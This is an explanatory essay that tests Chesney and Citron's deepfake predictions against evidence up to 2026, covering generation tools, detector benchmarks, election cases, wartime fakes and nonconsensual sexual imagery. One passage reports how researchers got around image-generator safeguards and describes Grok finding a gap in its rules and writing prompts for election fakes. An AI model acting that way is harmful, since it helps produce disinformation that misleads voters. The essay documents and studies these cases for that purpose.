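# How Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron's 2018–2019 deepfake predictions held up

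## What did Chesney and Citron predict, and did the technology develop as they expected?

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, audio recording or video made with machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from examples. The name comes from pornography, where early users of the technique put celebrities' faces into sex videos. In 2018 two American law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, began publishing forecasts of what else people would do with the technology. Chesney, of the University of Texas, studies national security law and cybersecurity and co-founded the website Lawfare. Citron, then at the University of Maryland and now at the University of Virginia, studies privacy and online abuse.

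Chesney and Citron made their forecasts in four texts. The earliest is *Deepfakes* (2018), a short, alarmed Lawfare post of February 21. In October 2018 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published their brief for policymakers, *Disinformation on Steroids*, and in December the magazine *Foreign Affairs* ran their essay *Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War*. They circulated a draft of the longest text, the law review article *Deep Fakes*, in July 2018, and the *California Law Review* published the article in December 2019, so a given sentence in it may date from any point in those seventeen months.

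Chesney and Citron use "deep fake" for any hyper-realistic digital falsification, which is broader than the usual sense. Many researchers use a separate word, "cheapfake", for misleading media made without AI, for example by slowing, cutting or relabelling real footage. The article's opening example looks more like a cheapfake. In 2018 someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, to replace the paper target González was tearing up with the US Constitution.

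Several of Chesney and Citron's other terms need defining. A decisional chokepoint is a short period in which people make an irrevocable decision, such as the day before a vote, so that a correction afterward comes too late. The liar's dividend is the advantage a liar gains when public awareness of deepfakes makes it easier to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Provenance is a verifiable record, attached to a file, of where the file came from and how it was edited. An alibi service would record a client's life continuously so that the client could disprove fakes. Section 230, the statute they return to most often, is the 1996 US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. A nonconsensual sexual deepfake, the one harm already common when they wrote, is a fake sexual image or video of a real person who never agreed to it.

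### How sure were they?

Chesney and Citron held some of these forecasts much more firmly than others.

| Forecast | Their words | Confidence | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools will spread | "sure to diffuse rapidly" | Certain | *Deep Fakes* |
| Fakes will support false claims about civilian casualties in war | "certain to be used" | Certain | *Deep Fakes* |
| A well-timed fake will change an election | "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later" | Certain, with conditions | *Deep Fakes* |
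| Liars will find denial easier | "will make it easier for liars to deny the truth" | Flat statement | *Deep Fakes* |
| Most victims of fake sex videos will be female | "In all likelihood" | Likely | *Deep Fakes* |
| Industry will agree on a provenance standard | "little reason to expect convergence" | Unlikely | Chesney and Citron, think-tank brief |
| Companies will sell alibi services | "might soon begin emerging" | Speculative | Chesney and Citron, *Foreign Affairs* |

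Chesney and Citron also describe many scenarios that would be unfair to score as predictions, because they only ask the reader to imagine them. Examples include emergency officials announcing a missile strike on Los Angeles, soldiers murdering civilians on camera, and a compromising clip that sinks a young athlete on the day of the professional draft. The Lawfare post describes its list as "terrifying possibilities".

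The election forecast is the hardest to assess because its confidence varies from text to text. In the think-tank brief, a deepfake "could tip an election", and in *Foreign Affairs* this is a "possibility". Only the law review article describes it as "bound" to happen, provided the attacker executes and times the fake well enough, and it gives no date. If a fake fails to swing a vote, the failure can be blamed on poor execution or timing, and if none has succeeded by 2026, one still could in 2028. Because the forecast is very hard to disprove, the fact that it hasn't been disproved is only weak evidence that it was right.

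In the *Foreign Affairs* essay, Chesney and Citron also hedged, writing that deepfakes "will not necessarily be disastrous" because detection will improve, plaintiffs will occasionally win in court and platforms will gradually get better at removing fakes. Between this passage and the darker ones, nearly any outcome short of calm fits something they wrote. However, they were trying to get lawmakers to act, so they were warning of a danger rather than betting on an outcome. Their claims about the technology are easier to check because they specify a mechanism and a direction.

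### Did the tools spread?

*Deep Fakes* predicted that the technology would spread rapidly. It argued that a dangerous technology stays in few hands when it needs a tangible input that is hard to get, as a nuclear weapon needs plutonium. Deepfakes need only knowledge and data, and the academics and companies who have the knowledge want to publish it or sell it. User-friendly tools would follow, as they had with Photoshop. In their think-tank brief, Chesney and Citron predicted that such tools would be cheaply available to anyone "not long from now."

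Chesney and Citron expected one technique, the generative adversarial network (GAN), to drive the development of deepfakes. A GAN is a pair of neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many internal numbers. One network, the generator, produces fakes, such as images of faces. The other, the discriminator, takes a mixture of real and generated faces and assigns each a probability of being real. After every round, the training procedure adjusts the discriminator to score real faces higher and fakes lower, then adjusts the generator so that its next fakes score higher. If training succeeds, after many thousands of rounds the discriminator does no better than chance. Chesney and Citron were so pessimistic about detection partly because the method has a forgery detector built into it.

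GANs improved and are still in use, but other methods overtook them. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures in small steps until only noise remains, and the model learns to estimate the noise at each step. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts its estimate, guided by a written description of the scene. For voice cloning, developers first train a speech model on recordings of many people. A second component then converts a short sample of one person's speech into a list of numbers that captures how the voice sounds, and the speech model uses those numbers to read any text in that voice. Lin, Lin and Walker (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, attribute the recent surge in deepfakes to GANs, diffusion models and large language models that handle images. Chesney and Citron therefore named the wrong technique, or only one of several,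 but their argument about scarcity still holds because it did not depend on which technique was used.

Newer systems need much less source material than the deepfakes the article describes. Its main example is a *New York Times* reporter who used FakeApp, a free face-swapping program, to put the reporter's own face on the actor Chris Pratt. That took 1,861 images of the reporter and 1,023 of Pratt, and the result was only semi-realistic. For a convincing video, the reporter had to bring in someone with experience. The article also mentions a user of the chat service Discord who made a "pretty good" sex video of a former schoolmate from about 380 photographs on social media. The numbers were this large because FakeApp had to be trained on each face more or less from scratch. Newer systems are already trained on faces and voices in general, so they need only enough material to capture a particular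 person's.

By January 2024, a politically usable fake cost almost nothing to make. Before the New Hampshire primary, robocalls in a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged Democrats not to vote. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. Between February and August 2026, the center's researchers tested consumer AI products and got convincing pictures of election fraud from typed descriptions. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that the tools often added government seals and real officials that nobody had asked for.

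The number of photographs a forger must supply has fallen from thousands to none for a still picture of a well-known official. This is not quite a fair comparison, since the reporter wanted a video and was not famous. To imitate a private person, a forger still needs a picture or voice sample of that person, but only a little material is enough, and most people have put that much online.

In *Foreign Affairs* Chesney and Citron had expected that access to such training material would soon be the "only practical constraint" on making a deepfake. That seems to have been true for a few years and then stopped being true. What mostly stands in a casual forger's way in 2026 is the set of rules that companies build into their products, and these rules leak. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, gives examples from the Brennan Center's tests:

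- Runway, an image and video generator, drew a person tampering with mail but swapped the ballots for ordinary letters. The researchers uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini and asked for the ballots back, and Gemini obliged.
- The slower, more deliberate version of ChatGPT refused to take a "fictional" watermark off a fake Homeland Security memo. The fast version took it off on request.
- xAI's Grok observed that its list of disallowed activities did not include election disinformation. By Norden's account it then wrote a hundred prompts for making more fakes, which most of the other chatbots had refused to do.

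Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran the image tests on six generators in October for *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* and found real safety improvements at only one company. ChatGPT now answered with cartoons. Gemini had dropped the visible watermark it used in the spring, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. Chesney and Citron had expected versions with "alarmingly few safeguards" to appear on the black market, but a forger in 2026 hardly needs the black market because mainstream products have patchy safeguards.

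Counts of deepfakes are less reliable than tests of the tools because no one has a complete record of deepfakes. Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, repeats an estimate that the number grew by roughly 900% a year, or tenfold, from 2023 to 2025. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of reach. It collects suspect media that people flagged during 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The Lawfare post had said that the capacity would spread "rapidly and globally". Both words look right, although cheap general-purpose tools took four or five years to arrive.

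### Did detection fall behind?

Chesney and Citron wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that detection "will improve", but in the think-tank brief they described it as "lagging behind" the making of fakes. They explained how both could be true. In June 2018, computer scientists at Dartmouth and the University at Albany announced a program that detected deepfakes by their unnatural blinking. Chesney and Citron replied that forgers would train the next GAN on videos of people blinking normally. In both the Lawfare post and the law review article, they quoted Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher then at Dartmouth, who said that technology able to tell real from fake conclusively was "decades away".

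Eight years is too short to settle a claim about decades, but it allows a check on progress. The fairest check uses fakes that actually circulated, because detectors do very well on the laboratory collections their makers train them on. Chandra and colleagues ran open-source detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The detectors had scored close to 1 on older test sets. On the 2024 material, their AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, and the best of them scored 0.58.

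Commercial products did better. The leading one classified 82% of the images correctly, and Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, got a simple open model to 81% just by tuning it more carefully. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that no commercial system reached 90% on the collection. Chandra and colleagues think 90% should be attainable, because their trained human labellers disagreed with one another on fewer than a tenth of the items. The collection probably leans towards hard cases, since people tended to submit media they could not judge for themselves. But when Lin and colleagues tested detectors on political deepfakes shared on social media since 2018, they also found that paid tools beat free ones and that all of them struggled.

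Detectors also did poorly in the newest results. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed news events and fact-checks to collect 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated in public, along with 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes a detector identifies and the share of genuine photographs it labels as genuine, so guessing scores 50%. Ten specialised visual detectors averaged 58%. One of them scored 61%, though it had averaged 95% on other test collections. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, averaged 73%. The best of these, a version of Gemini, scored 79%, identifying 60% of the fakes and 98% of the genuine photographs.

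Suppose a platform receives 10,000 images in a day and 100 of them are fake. At these rates, the average visual detector in the test would catch about 28 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 1,150 genuine photographs. The Gemini model would catch 60 and wrongly flag about 155, so even then most of the flagged images would be genuine.

Small edits are especially hard to detect. In one image Yu and colleagues collected, someone had used AI to erase two parked vehicles from an otherwise real photograph to show that a fire hazard was gone. The general-purpose models sometimes succeeded by using knowledge of events rather than visual evidence. Moonshot's Kimi judged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire to be fake, partly on the grounds that the sign had survived. OpenAI's GPT judged the same picture to be real, citing its realistic lighting.

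The lag seems to arise because detectors learn the quirks of last year's generators, new generators have different quirks, and ordinary sharing blurs whatever traces are left. Chesney and Citron, like Farid, pictured an arms race in which forgers study the detectors and train against them. Some forgers may do so, but the results of these tests can be explained without it. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) describes a simulation of ordinary sharing in which researchers recompressed AI videos, halved their resolution, lowered the frame rate and added a fake news badge. As the changes piled up, detectors built on multimodal models moved towards classifying every video as real.

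Farid, now at the University of California, Berkeley, has become more hopeful about one part of the problem. In *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, an interview in Scientific American, he says he expects reliable checks on live video calls before reliable checks on files. A forger on a call has to produce the fake in real time, while the defender can wait five seconds and collect hundreds of frames. A forger with a file can work on it all day. Farid's company, GetReal, sells a product that checks calls, so his optimism calls for some caution, but his reasoning is sound on its own. The 2018 texts focus on recordings and hardly prepared anyone for fakes on live calls. Farid says that people impersonate others on Zoom, and that an attorney on a sensitive case got a call from Farid's number in a clone of his voice.

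People have also become worse at spotting AI-generated images unaided. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults recognise images from early versions of Midjourney, a popular image generator, about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. An expert told CBS News for *Can you spot an AI image?* that distorted fingers and strange eyes, which used to give these images away, have largely disappeared. Training does help with faces. *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that researchers at the Australian National University nearly doubled volunteers' accuracy by teaching them to look at six features. But most people browsing a feed have had no training, and it is unclear whether it would also help with images of other things, such as a burning building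 or a ballot box.

Many of them will ask a chatbot instead, and the Brennan Center tested that too. Its researchers gave the fakes they had just generated back to the chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Ahmed writes that most of the chatbots got it wrong, even on images they had made themselves. Norden told Hendrix that the chatbots were "uniformly bad" at this, and that they made up events that the pictures supposedly showed and credited the pictures to real photographers. The same products did well on text, where all six that the researchers tried refused to endorse false claims about elections. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) also reported that several chatbots gave it misinformation when it asked about fake content online.

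This is hard to reconcile with the 73% average that Yu and colleagues found for general-purpose models. Part of the reason may be that their images had been in the news, so a model could draw on the story behind them, whereas the Brennan Center's images were minutes old and had no story. The 73% also overstates how well the models detected fakes, since they missed nearly half of them.

Gemini improved during the study by reading labels embedded in images, without getting better at judging the images by their appearance. On August 2, a California law began requiring AI companies to put a machine-readable label in the images their tools generate. Of the chatbots the Brennan Center tested after that date, only Gemini read the labels, and it told users that the presence or absence of a label was only one piece of evidence. Ahmed (2026) found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images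 Despite New Law* that most chatbots still weren't checking for labels two months later.

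## Have deepfakes decided elections or changed wars?

Chesney and Citron took their model of election interference from France. Just before the presidential runoff of May 2017, hackers posted a large collection of emails and documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign online, with some forgeries mixed in. Chesney and Citron blamed Russia and wrote that the operation failed because the hackers were clumsy and easy to trace, the material contained little scandal, Macron's staff had planted false documents to confuse the thieves, and the release left time for a rebuttal. They wrote that a more careful attacker could have waited for a decisional chokepoint, such as the opening of the polls, and then released a convincing video of Macron doing something shocking. In a larger set of elections, they added, such fakes would "at least cast a shadow of illegitimacy" over the process.

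### Fakes released just before a vote

Slovakia came closest to this scenario. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 30, 2023, an audio recording spread on social media in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. Slovakia bans campaigning and election coverage for 48 hours before a vote, which made a rebuttal harder to spread. Facebook's rules on manipulated media covered only video at the time. Šimečka's party lost with about 18% of the vote, to about 23% for Robert Fico's Smer.

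Some commentators called this the first election that a deepfake had swung, so it arguably acquired the shadow that Chesney and Citron described. The evidence that the recording changed the result is weak. Smer won by nearly 150,000 votes, although a smaller shift can also matter in a coalition system. Exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead, but their gap with the result isn't evidence of a late swing. Exit polls question people who have just voted, so they would already reflect any votes the recording had changed, and the gap must come from something else, such as poor sampling. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024), argue that many Slovak voters were already receptive to pro-Russian disinformation, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

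Ireland had a similar case in October 2025. Days before the presidential election, a fake bulletin imitating the national broadcaster, RTÉ, showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The fake was very well suited to a chokepoint, yet Connolly won with about 63% of the vote. She had been well ahead in the polls, so the case is weak evidence of what the same fake would do in a close race.

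Robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice went out on January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. The state's attorney general estimated the number of calls at between 5,000 and 25,000. The recording cost about a dollar to make and told Democrats to save their votes for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

Chesney and Citron had expected the makers of deepfakes to be hard to identify. In this case, investigators used phone companies' records to trace the calls to a Texas firm, Life Corporation, in about two weeks. Later in February, a New Orleans magician, Paul Carpenter, told NBC News that the political consultant Steve Kramer had paid him for the recording, and Kramer admitted it. Kramer had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, whose campaign denied knowing about the calls. Nobody has publicly identified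 the maker of the Slovak audio. The calls were probably easier to trace because phone companies keep records, while an anonymous social media account may leave investigators with little to follow.

They had also expected the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, to have little role, but it became the main enforcer. In February 2024 it ruled that its existing limits on artificial voices in robocalls covered cloned voices, and it later fined Kramer $6 million. A phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million to settle. Chesney and Citron were thinking of fakes on the internet, where the FCC still has little power, and overlooked the telephone. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that rules against such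 robocalls had existed for years, and that Kramer could have hired a voice impersonator instead.

In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges, half for voter suppression and half for impersonating a candidate. The defence had argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had refused to recognise it. Biden's name was not on the ballot for the same reason, but he won as a write-in candidate with about 64% of the vote. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that the calls worked only on people who believed the president was phoning them personally to ask them not to vote. The calls may have kept some people at home, but nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how many.

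### How many fakes were there in 2020 and 2024?

Malicious deepfakes were almost absent from the 2020 US election. According to Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, the faked video that people discussed most in the months before the vote showed Biden sticking his tongue out. Meneses gives four reasons for the quiet:

- Facebook and Twitter had adopted rules against manipulated media early that year.
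- California and Texas had passed laws against election deepfakes.
- A convincing deepfake still took skill, data and money, while selective editing and plain lies worked well enough.
- The public had become more alert to disinformation since 2016.

Meneses concludes that the warnings were exaggerated but that the exaggeration helped, because it made platforms and legislators act before the harm arrived. Meneses quotes Chesney and Citron among those who gave such warnings. If Meneses is right, they helped to prevent what they had predicted, so a quiet 2020 shouldn't count against them.

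It is hard to test whether forgers were deterred, because an election without deepfakes would look the same if they had never been interested. Automatic filters cannot explain much of the absence, because the winning program in Facebook's detection contest missed more than a third of the deepfakes in the test collection. A better explanation seems to be that other kinds of lies were easily available, since ordinary false news kept spreading in 2020 despite the warnings.

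Deceptive deepfakes were still fairly rare in 2024, and difficulty no longer explained much of that, because anyone could make one by then. Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making similar content without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, for example, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

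Cheapfakes were much more common than deepfakes. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, documented misinformation about the 2024 US election and found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. One Indian cheapfake cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict victory for his opponent, Narendra Modi.

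These counts include only what journalists and fact-checkers noticed, so they probably miss most of what people forwarded privately. The German Marshall Fund, another think tank, listed 133 election deepfakes over a slightly longer period. That is more than 78, but still few for a year in which dozens of countries voted. Researchers writing for Brookings, who kept their own archive of AI in the US campaign, also saw little widespread deception.

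An expert quoted by NPR (2024) was more pessimistic, describing "a general polluting of the information ecosystem" in which people started to give up. Some of that year's most prominent fakes were also made quite openly. In Indonesia, the Golkar party released a deepfake of the dictator Suharto, who had died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Golkar backed Suharto's son-in-law, Prabowo Subianto, who went on to win the presidency. But Prabowo had also used cartoon avatars to soften his harsh military reputation, and nobody has shown that either tactic decided the vote.

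### Do deepfakes persuade people more than other lies?

Experiments can measure the influence of deepfakes, which counting them can't. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran two experiments with 5,750 Americans for *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025). In one, participants read a simulated news feed. Some feeds included an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, randomly presented as a deepfake video, audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed it, but the audio and the text were about equally convincing.

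Barari and colleagues made their videos several years ago, and current deepfakes look better. But if written lies already persuade people about as well as a fairly realistic video, more realism may not add much. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. People accept claims that match what they already think, and it is hard to persuade anyone else, even with a sophisticated fake.

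A smaller Dutch experiment did find some direct damage. Tom Dobber and colleagues (2020), in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, showed participants a deepfake of a Christian Democrat politician joking about the crucifixion. Participants thought less of the politician afterwards, but their opinion of the party hardly changed. In both experiments, people answered questions soon after watching, with no opposing campaign to tell them the video was fake, so neither provides much evidence about how deepfakes affect votes weeks later.

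Using AI in political ads can also hurt the candidate behind them. In an experiment that researcher Scott Brennen described to Marketplace (2024), labels disclosing the use of AI made viewers think worse of that candidate. The effects were small, partly because many viewers didn't notice the label.

### The 2026 midterms

*AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) cites a November 2025 study in which campaigns and other political actors were wary of generative AI because they feared that kind of backlash from the press and the public. A few months later, many of them were no longer so wary. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in February that candidates in the Texas primaries were using AI to mock their opponents.

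The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, counted ads made or enhanced with AI during the 2026 midterm campaign. In May it had 33, worth about $20 million. By early September it had 164, worth just under $80 million, according to its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) gives the project's count through October 11 as 220 ads, worth $137 million. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported that the $187 million total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 total was small, at an implied figure of about $60,000.

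The project's researchers find these ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, and they describe their list as an undercount. About 48% of the ads on the May list carried an AI disclaimer, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, but only 31% did by September. Because the researchers find some ads by searching for disclaimers, the true share with a disclaimer is probably even lower.

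James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets. In June the conservative nonprofit Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads about him. In one, a lifelike Talarico in a dress sang about giving hormones to children, to a tune from *The Sound of Music*. Tuquero notes that the real Talarico had said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Facebook showed the ads roughly 1.4 million times, counting repeat showings to the same person. The Senate Republicans' campaign committee had already used a fake Talarico to read out posts the real one had written. Later the campaign of the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, showed a fake Talarico defacing a Bible with a crayon.

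These fakes differed greatly from the Macron scenario. Chesney and Citron worried mostly about foreign agencies and people who hid their involvement, although they acknowledged that domestic actors would have motives too. In 2026, American parties, candidates and political groups paid for the fakes, often put their names on them and ran them for months. An ad against Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, included a spoken disclaimer that AI had helped make it, but the group behind the ad defended it as "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements".

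The 2026 ads also weaken the claim that AI adds little. Without AI, a few hundred dollars would pay for a Biden impersonator on a phone call, but not for a lifelike video of Talarico singing in a field. Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Tuquero that such falsehoods used to require "a full movie studio". Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates were reasonable for the cases they had in 2024, but they don't fit the 2026 ads well.

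Talarico won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, describes Republican strategists who said after heavy losses that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in their ads. Republicans ran most of the fakes and lost, but they might have lost by more without them. To find out whether the fakes moved any votes, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the ads. There are figures for spending and some for exposure, but as of early December nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

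### Did the election laws survive in court?

Legislators had largely accepted the chokepoint theory. California's 2019 law covered the 60 days before an election. The Texas ban covers 30, so it did not apply when Citizens for Sanity ran its ads in June. Solender reports that by October 2026, four states prohibited certain political deepfakes and 27 more required some form of disclosure. No federal law specifically covered AI-generated political ads.

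Chesney and Citron warned that broad bans on deepfakes would conflict with the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, and that courts were wary of laws against election lies. They were right about California. In 2024 the state passed a law against deceptive election deepfakes after Christopher Kohls, a conservative video maker, published a parody ad in a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. Kohls sued, and in October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, suspended most of the law, calling it a hammer where a scalpel was needed. He struck it down in August 2025. He also struck down a companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such material, but under Section 230 rather than the First Amendment.

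Kohls and a state legislator also challenged Minnesota's ban, but federal courts refused to suspend it in 2025, largely on procedural grounds, without settling whether it was constitutional. Disclosure rules are easier to defend than bans because they don't prohibit the speech, but they can still go too far. Mendez found that California's required label was so large that it would have filled the screen of a parody video.

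### War and diplomacy

The best-known wartime deepfake appeared on March 16, 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hackers broke into the news channel Ukraine 24, put a surrender message on its ticker and posted material from a deepfake video on its website. The video showed a fake President Volodymyr Zelensky standing at a podium and telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. The video also spread on Telegram and the Russian network VKontakte, and then on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter.

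Zelensky answered the same day with his own video, saying that only Russian soldiers should lay down their arms. The large American platforms began taking the fake down. It was poorly made. The head didn't fit the body, and the voice sounded wrong. Zelensky had also been posting videos from Kyiv almost daily, so Ukrainians knew how he looked and sounded, and he could reach them at once.

Ukraine's government had also warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release a deepfake of Zelensky surrendering. This is better evidence that warnings work than the 2020 election, because the government had described this particular fake in advance. But no one can separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the video's poor quality. A better forgery, released while Zelensky was cut off from the internet, would have been a harder test.

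Chesney and Citron were certain that fakes would support false claims about civilian casualties, and that has happened. In November 2023 the Associated Press reported on AI-generated pictures of bloodied infants in the rubble of Gaza, which circulated alongside many real pictures of dead and injured children. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, the BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, found that the three most popular fake videos had more than 100 million views in total. There is no sign that any of these fakes changed a military decision.

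They also suggested in their think-tank brief that someone might send fakes privately to officials, where the public could not debunk them. In June 2025 someone used an AI-generated voice and a Signal account to pose as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to a State Department cable that the *Washington Post* obtained, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The department thought the impostor wanted information or access to accounts. Officials called the attempts unsuccessful, and nobody has publicly named the impostor.

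In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, who had just left office as Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller's politically loaded questions, not the picture, made Cardin suspicious, and he ended the call. One question was whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Private deception is probably the part of the forecast that is hardest to test with public evidence, because an official who was fooled may never find out or may prefer not to disclose it.

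Chesney and Citron also feared that fakes would set off violence, and gave the example of a video of an American general burning a Koran. The closest case may be a fake recording of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, from November 2023. In it, Khan seemed to disparage Armistice Day, when Britain remembers its war dead, and to say that a pro-Palestinian march planned for the same day mattered more. Far-right protesters clashed with police in London on Armistice Day, and Khan later said that the recording had nearly caused serious disorder. But political tension over the march was building before the recording spread, so it is unclear how many people came because of the recording.

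A cheapfake is more plausibly linked to deaths than any deepfake. In 2018 mobs in India killed more than 20 people over rumours about child kidnappers, and one of the videos feeding those rumours was a Pakistani child-safety film with its explanatory ending cut off. In Gabon, soldiers attempted a coup in January 2019 after President Ali Bongo, who had been out of sight for months, appeared in a video that they believed was fake. However, Meneses reports that Bongo later confirmed it was real.

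## Who has been harmed, and did the law respond as predicted?

The harm to private people is much easier to establish than any effect on votes. Chesney and Citron expected four kinds of harm. Abusers would put people, mostly women, into fake sex videos. Blackmailers would threaten to release a fake unless the victim handed over money, secrets or real nude pictures. Criminals would support false kidnapping claims with fake recordings of the supposed hostage. Rivals would sabotage careers and relationships; the Lawfare post's example was "fake evidence of a racist comment".

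Chesney and Citron gave these harms different weight in different texts. They discussed them first and at length in the law review article. But in the Lawfare post they described sexual deepfakes as "just the tip of the iceberg", and in *Foreign Affairs* they wrote that the "most frightening applications" may well be in politics and international affairs.

### How common are nonconsensual sexual deepfakes?

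In 2019 Deeptrace, a Dutch company that sold deepfake detection, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly twice as many as in December 2018. It classified 96% as nonconsensual pornography. The pornographic videos it analysed depicted only women, nearly all of them actresses or musicians.

The census covered only public videos that Deeptrace could find. It left out still images and anything people sent privately, so it probably missed most fakes of ordinary women. The 96% figure is also a share of videos and doesn't measure harm. It doesn't describe 2026 either, although people still quote it as if it did.

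The Lawfare comparison to an iceberg suggests that sexual abuse would be a small part of the problem. That looks wrong as a forecast of how common each harm would be. The *Foreign Affairs* ranking is easier to defend because it concerns the worst cases. A fake that started a war would do more damage than any one sex video, and eight years without such a fake don't prove that the danger was small. The ranking probably reflected the magazine's foreign policy readership rather than ignorance, since Citron had already written a book about online abuse. Still, a lawmaker who read only that essay would have prepared for the wrong problem first.

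Surveys can pick up private abuse that a count of websites misses. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, reported in 2025 on a survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20. About one in 17 said someone had made a sexual deepfake of them, and one in eight said they knew a victim. The second figure is a poor guide to the number of victims, because a whole class may know the same one.

UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been victims of deepfakes within a year. In some of those countries, that was one child in 25. The estimate scales up children's survey answers, so it misses victims who won't tell an interviewer or don't know that a fake of them exists.

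Figures for adults vary more. In a survey of about 1,700 people for British police, published in November 2025, 7% said they had appeared in an intimate deepfake. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries for a 2024 paper and found a rate of 2.2%. The problem probably grew between the two surveys, but they used different questions and covered different countries, so the gap doesn't measure the growth.

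Chesney and Citron foresaw that ordinary women would become targets of people they knew. *Deep Fakes* quotes a Reddit user who wanted to make a sex video of an ex-girlfriend, and it warns that a fake could keep a victim from being hired because employers search for applicants online. But they did not discuss children doing this to their classmates. A schoolboy with an app may need only a few spare minutes, without the grudge or persistence of the stalkers and vengeful former partners they described. In 2023 more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo found that boys had circulated fake nude pictures of them, and a youth court later put 15 boys on probation. Similar cases followed in many American schools.

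### Grok

Chesney and Citron also didn't foresee that a major company's chatbot would make these images on request and post them in public. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, describes a Virginia lawsuit which says that Musk's companies gave all users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, tools for generating and editing images in December 2025. Within days, users were using it to sexualise photographs of strangers. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, writes that the victims were mainly women and girls, that some pictures showed women in violent and humiliating scenes, and that Musk at first laughed at the images.

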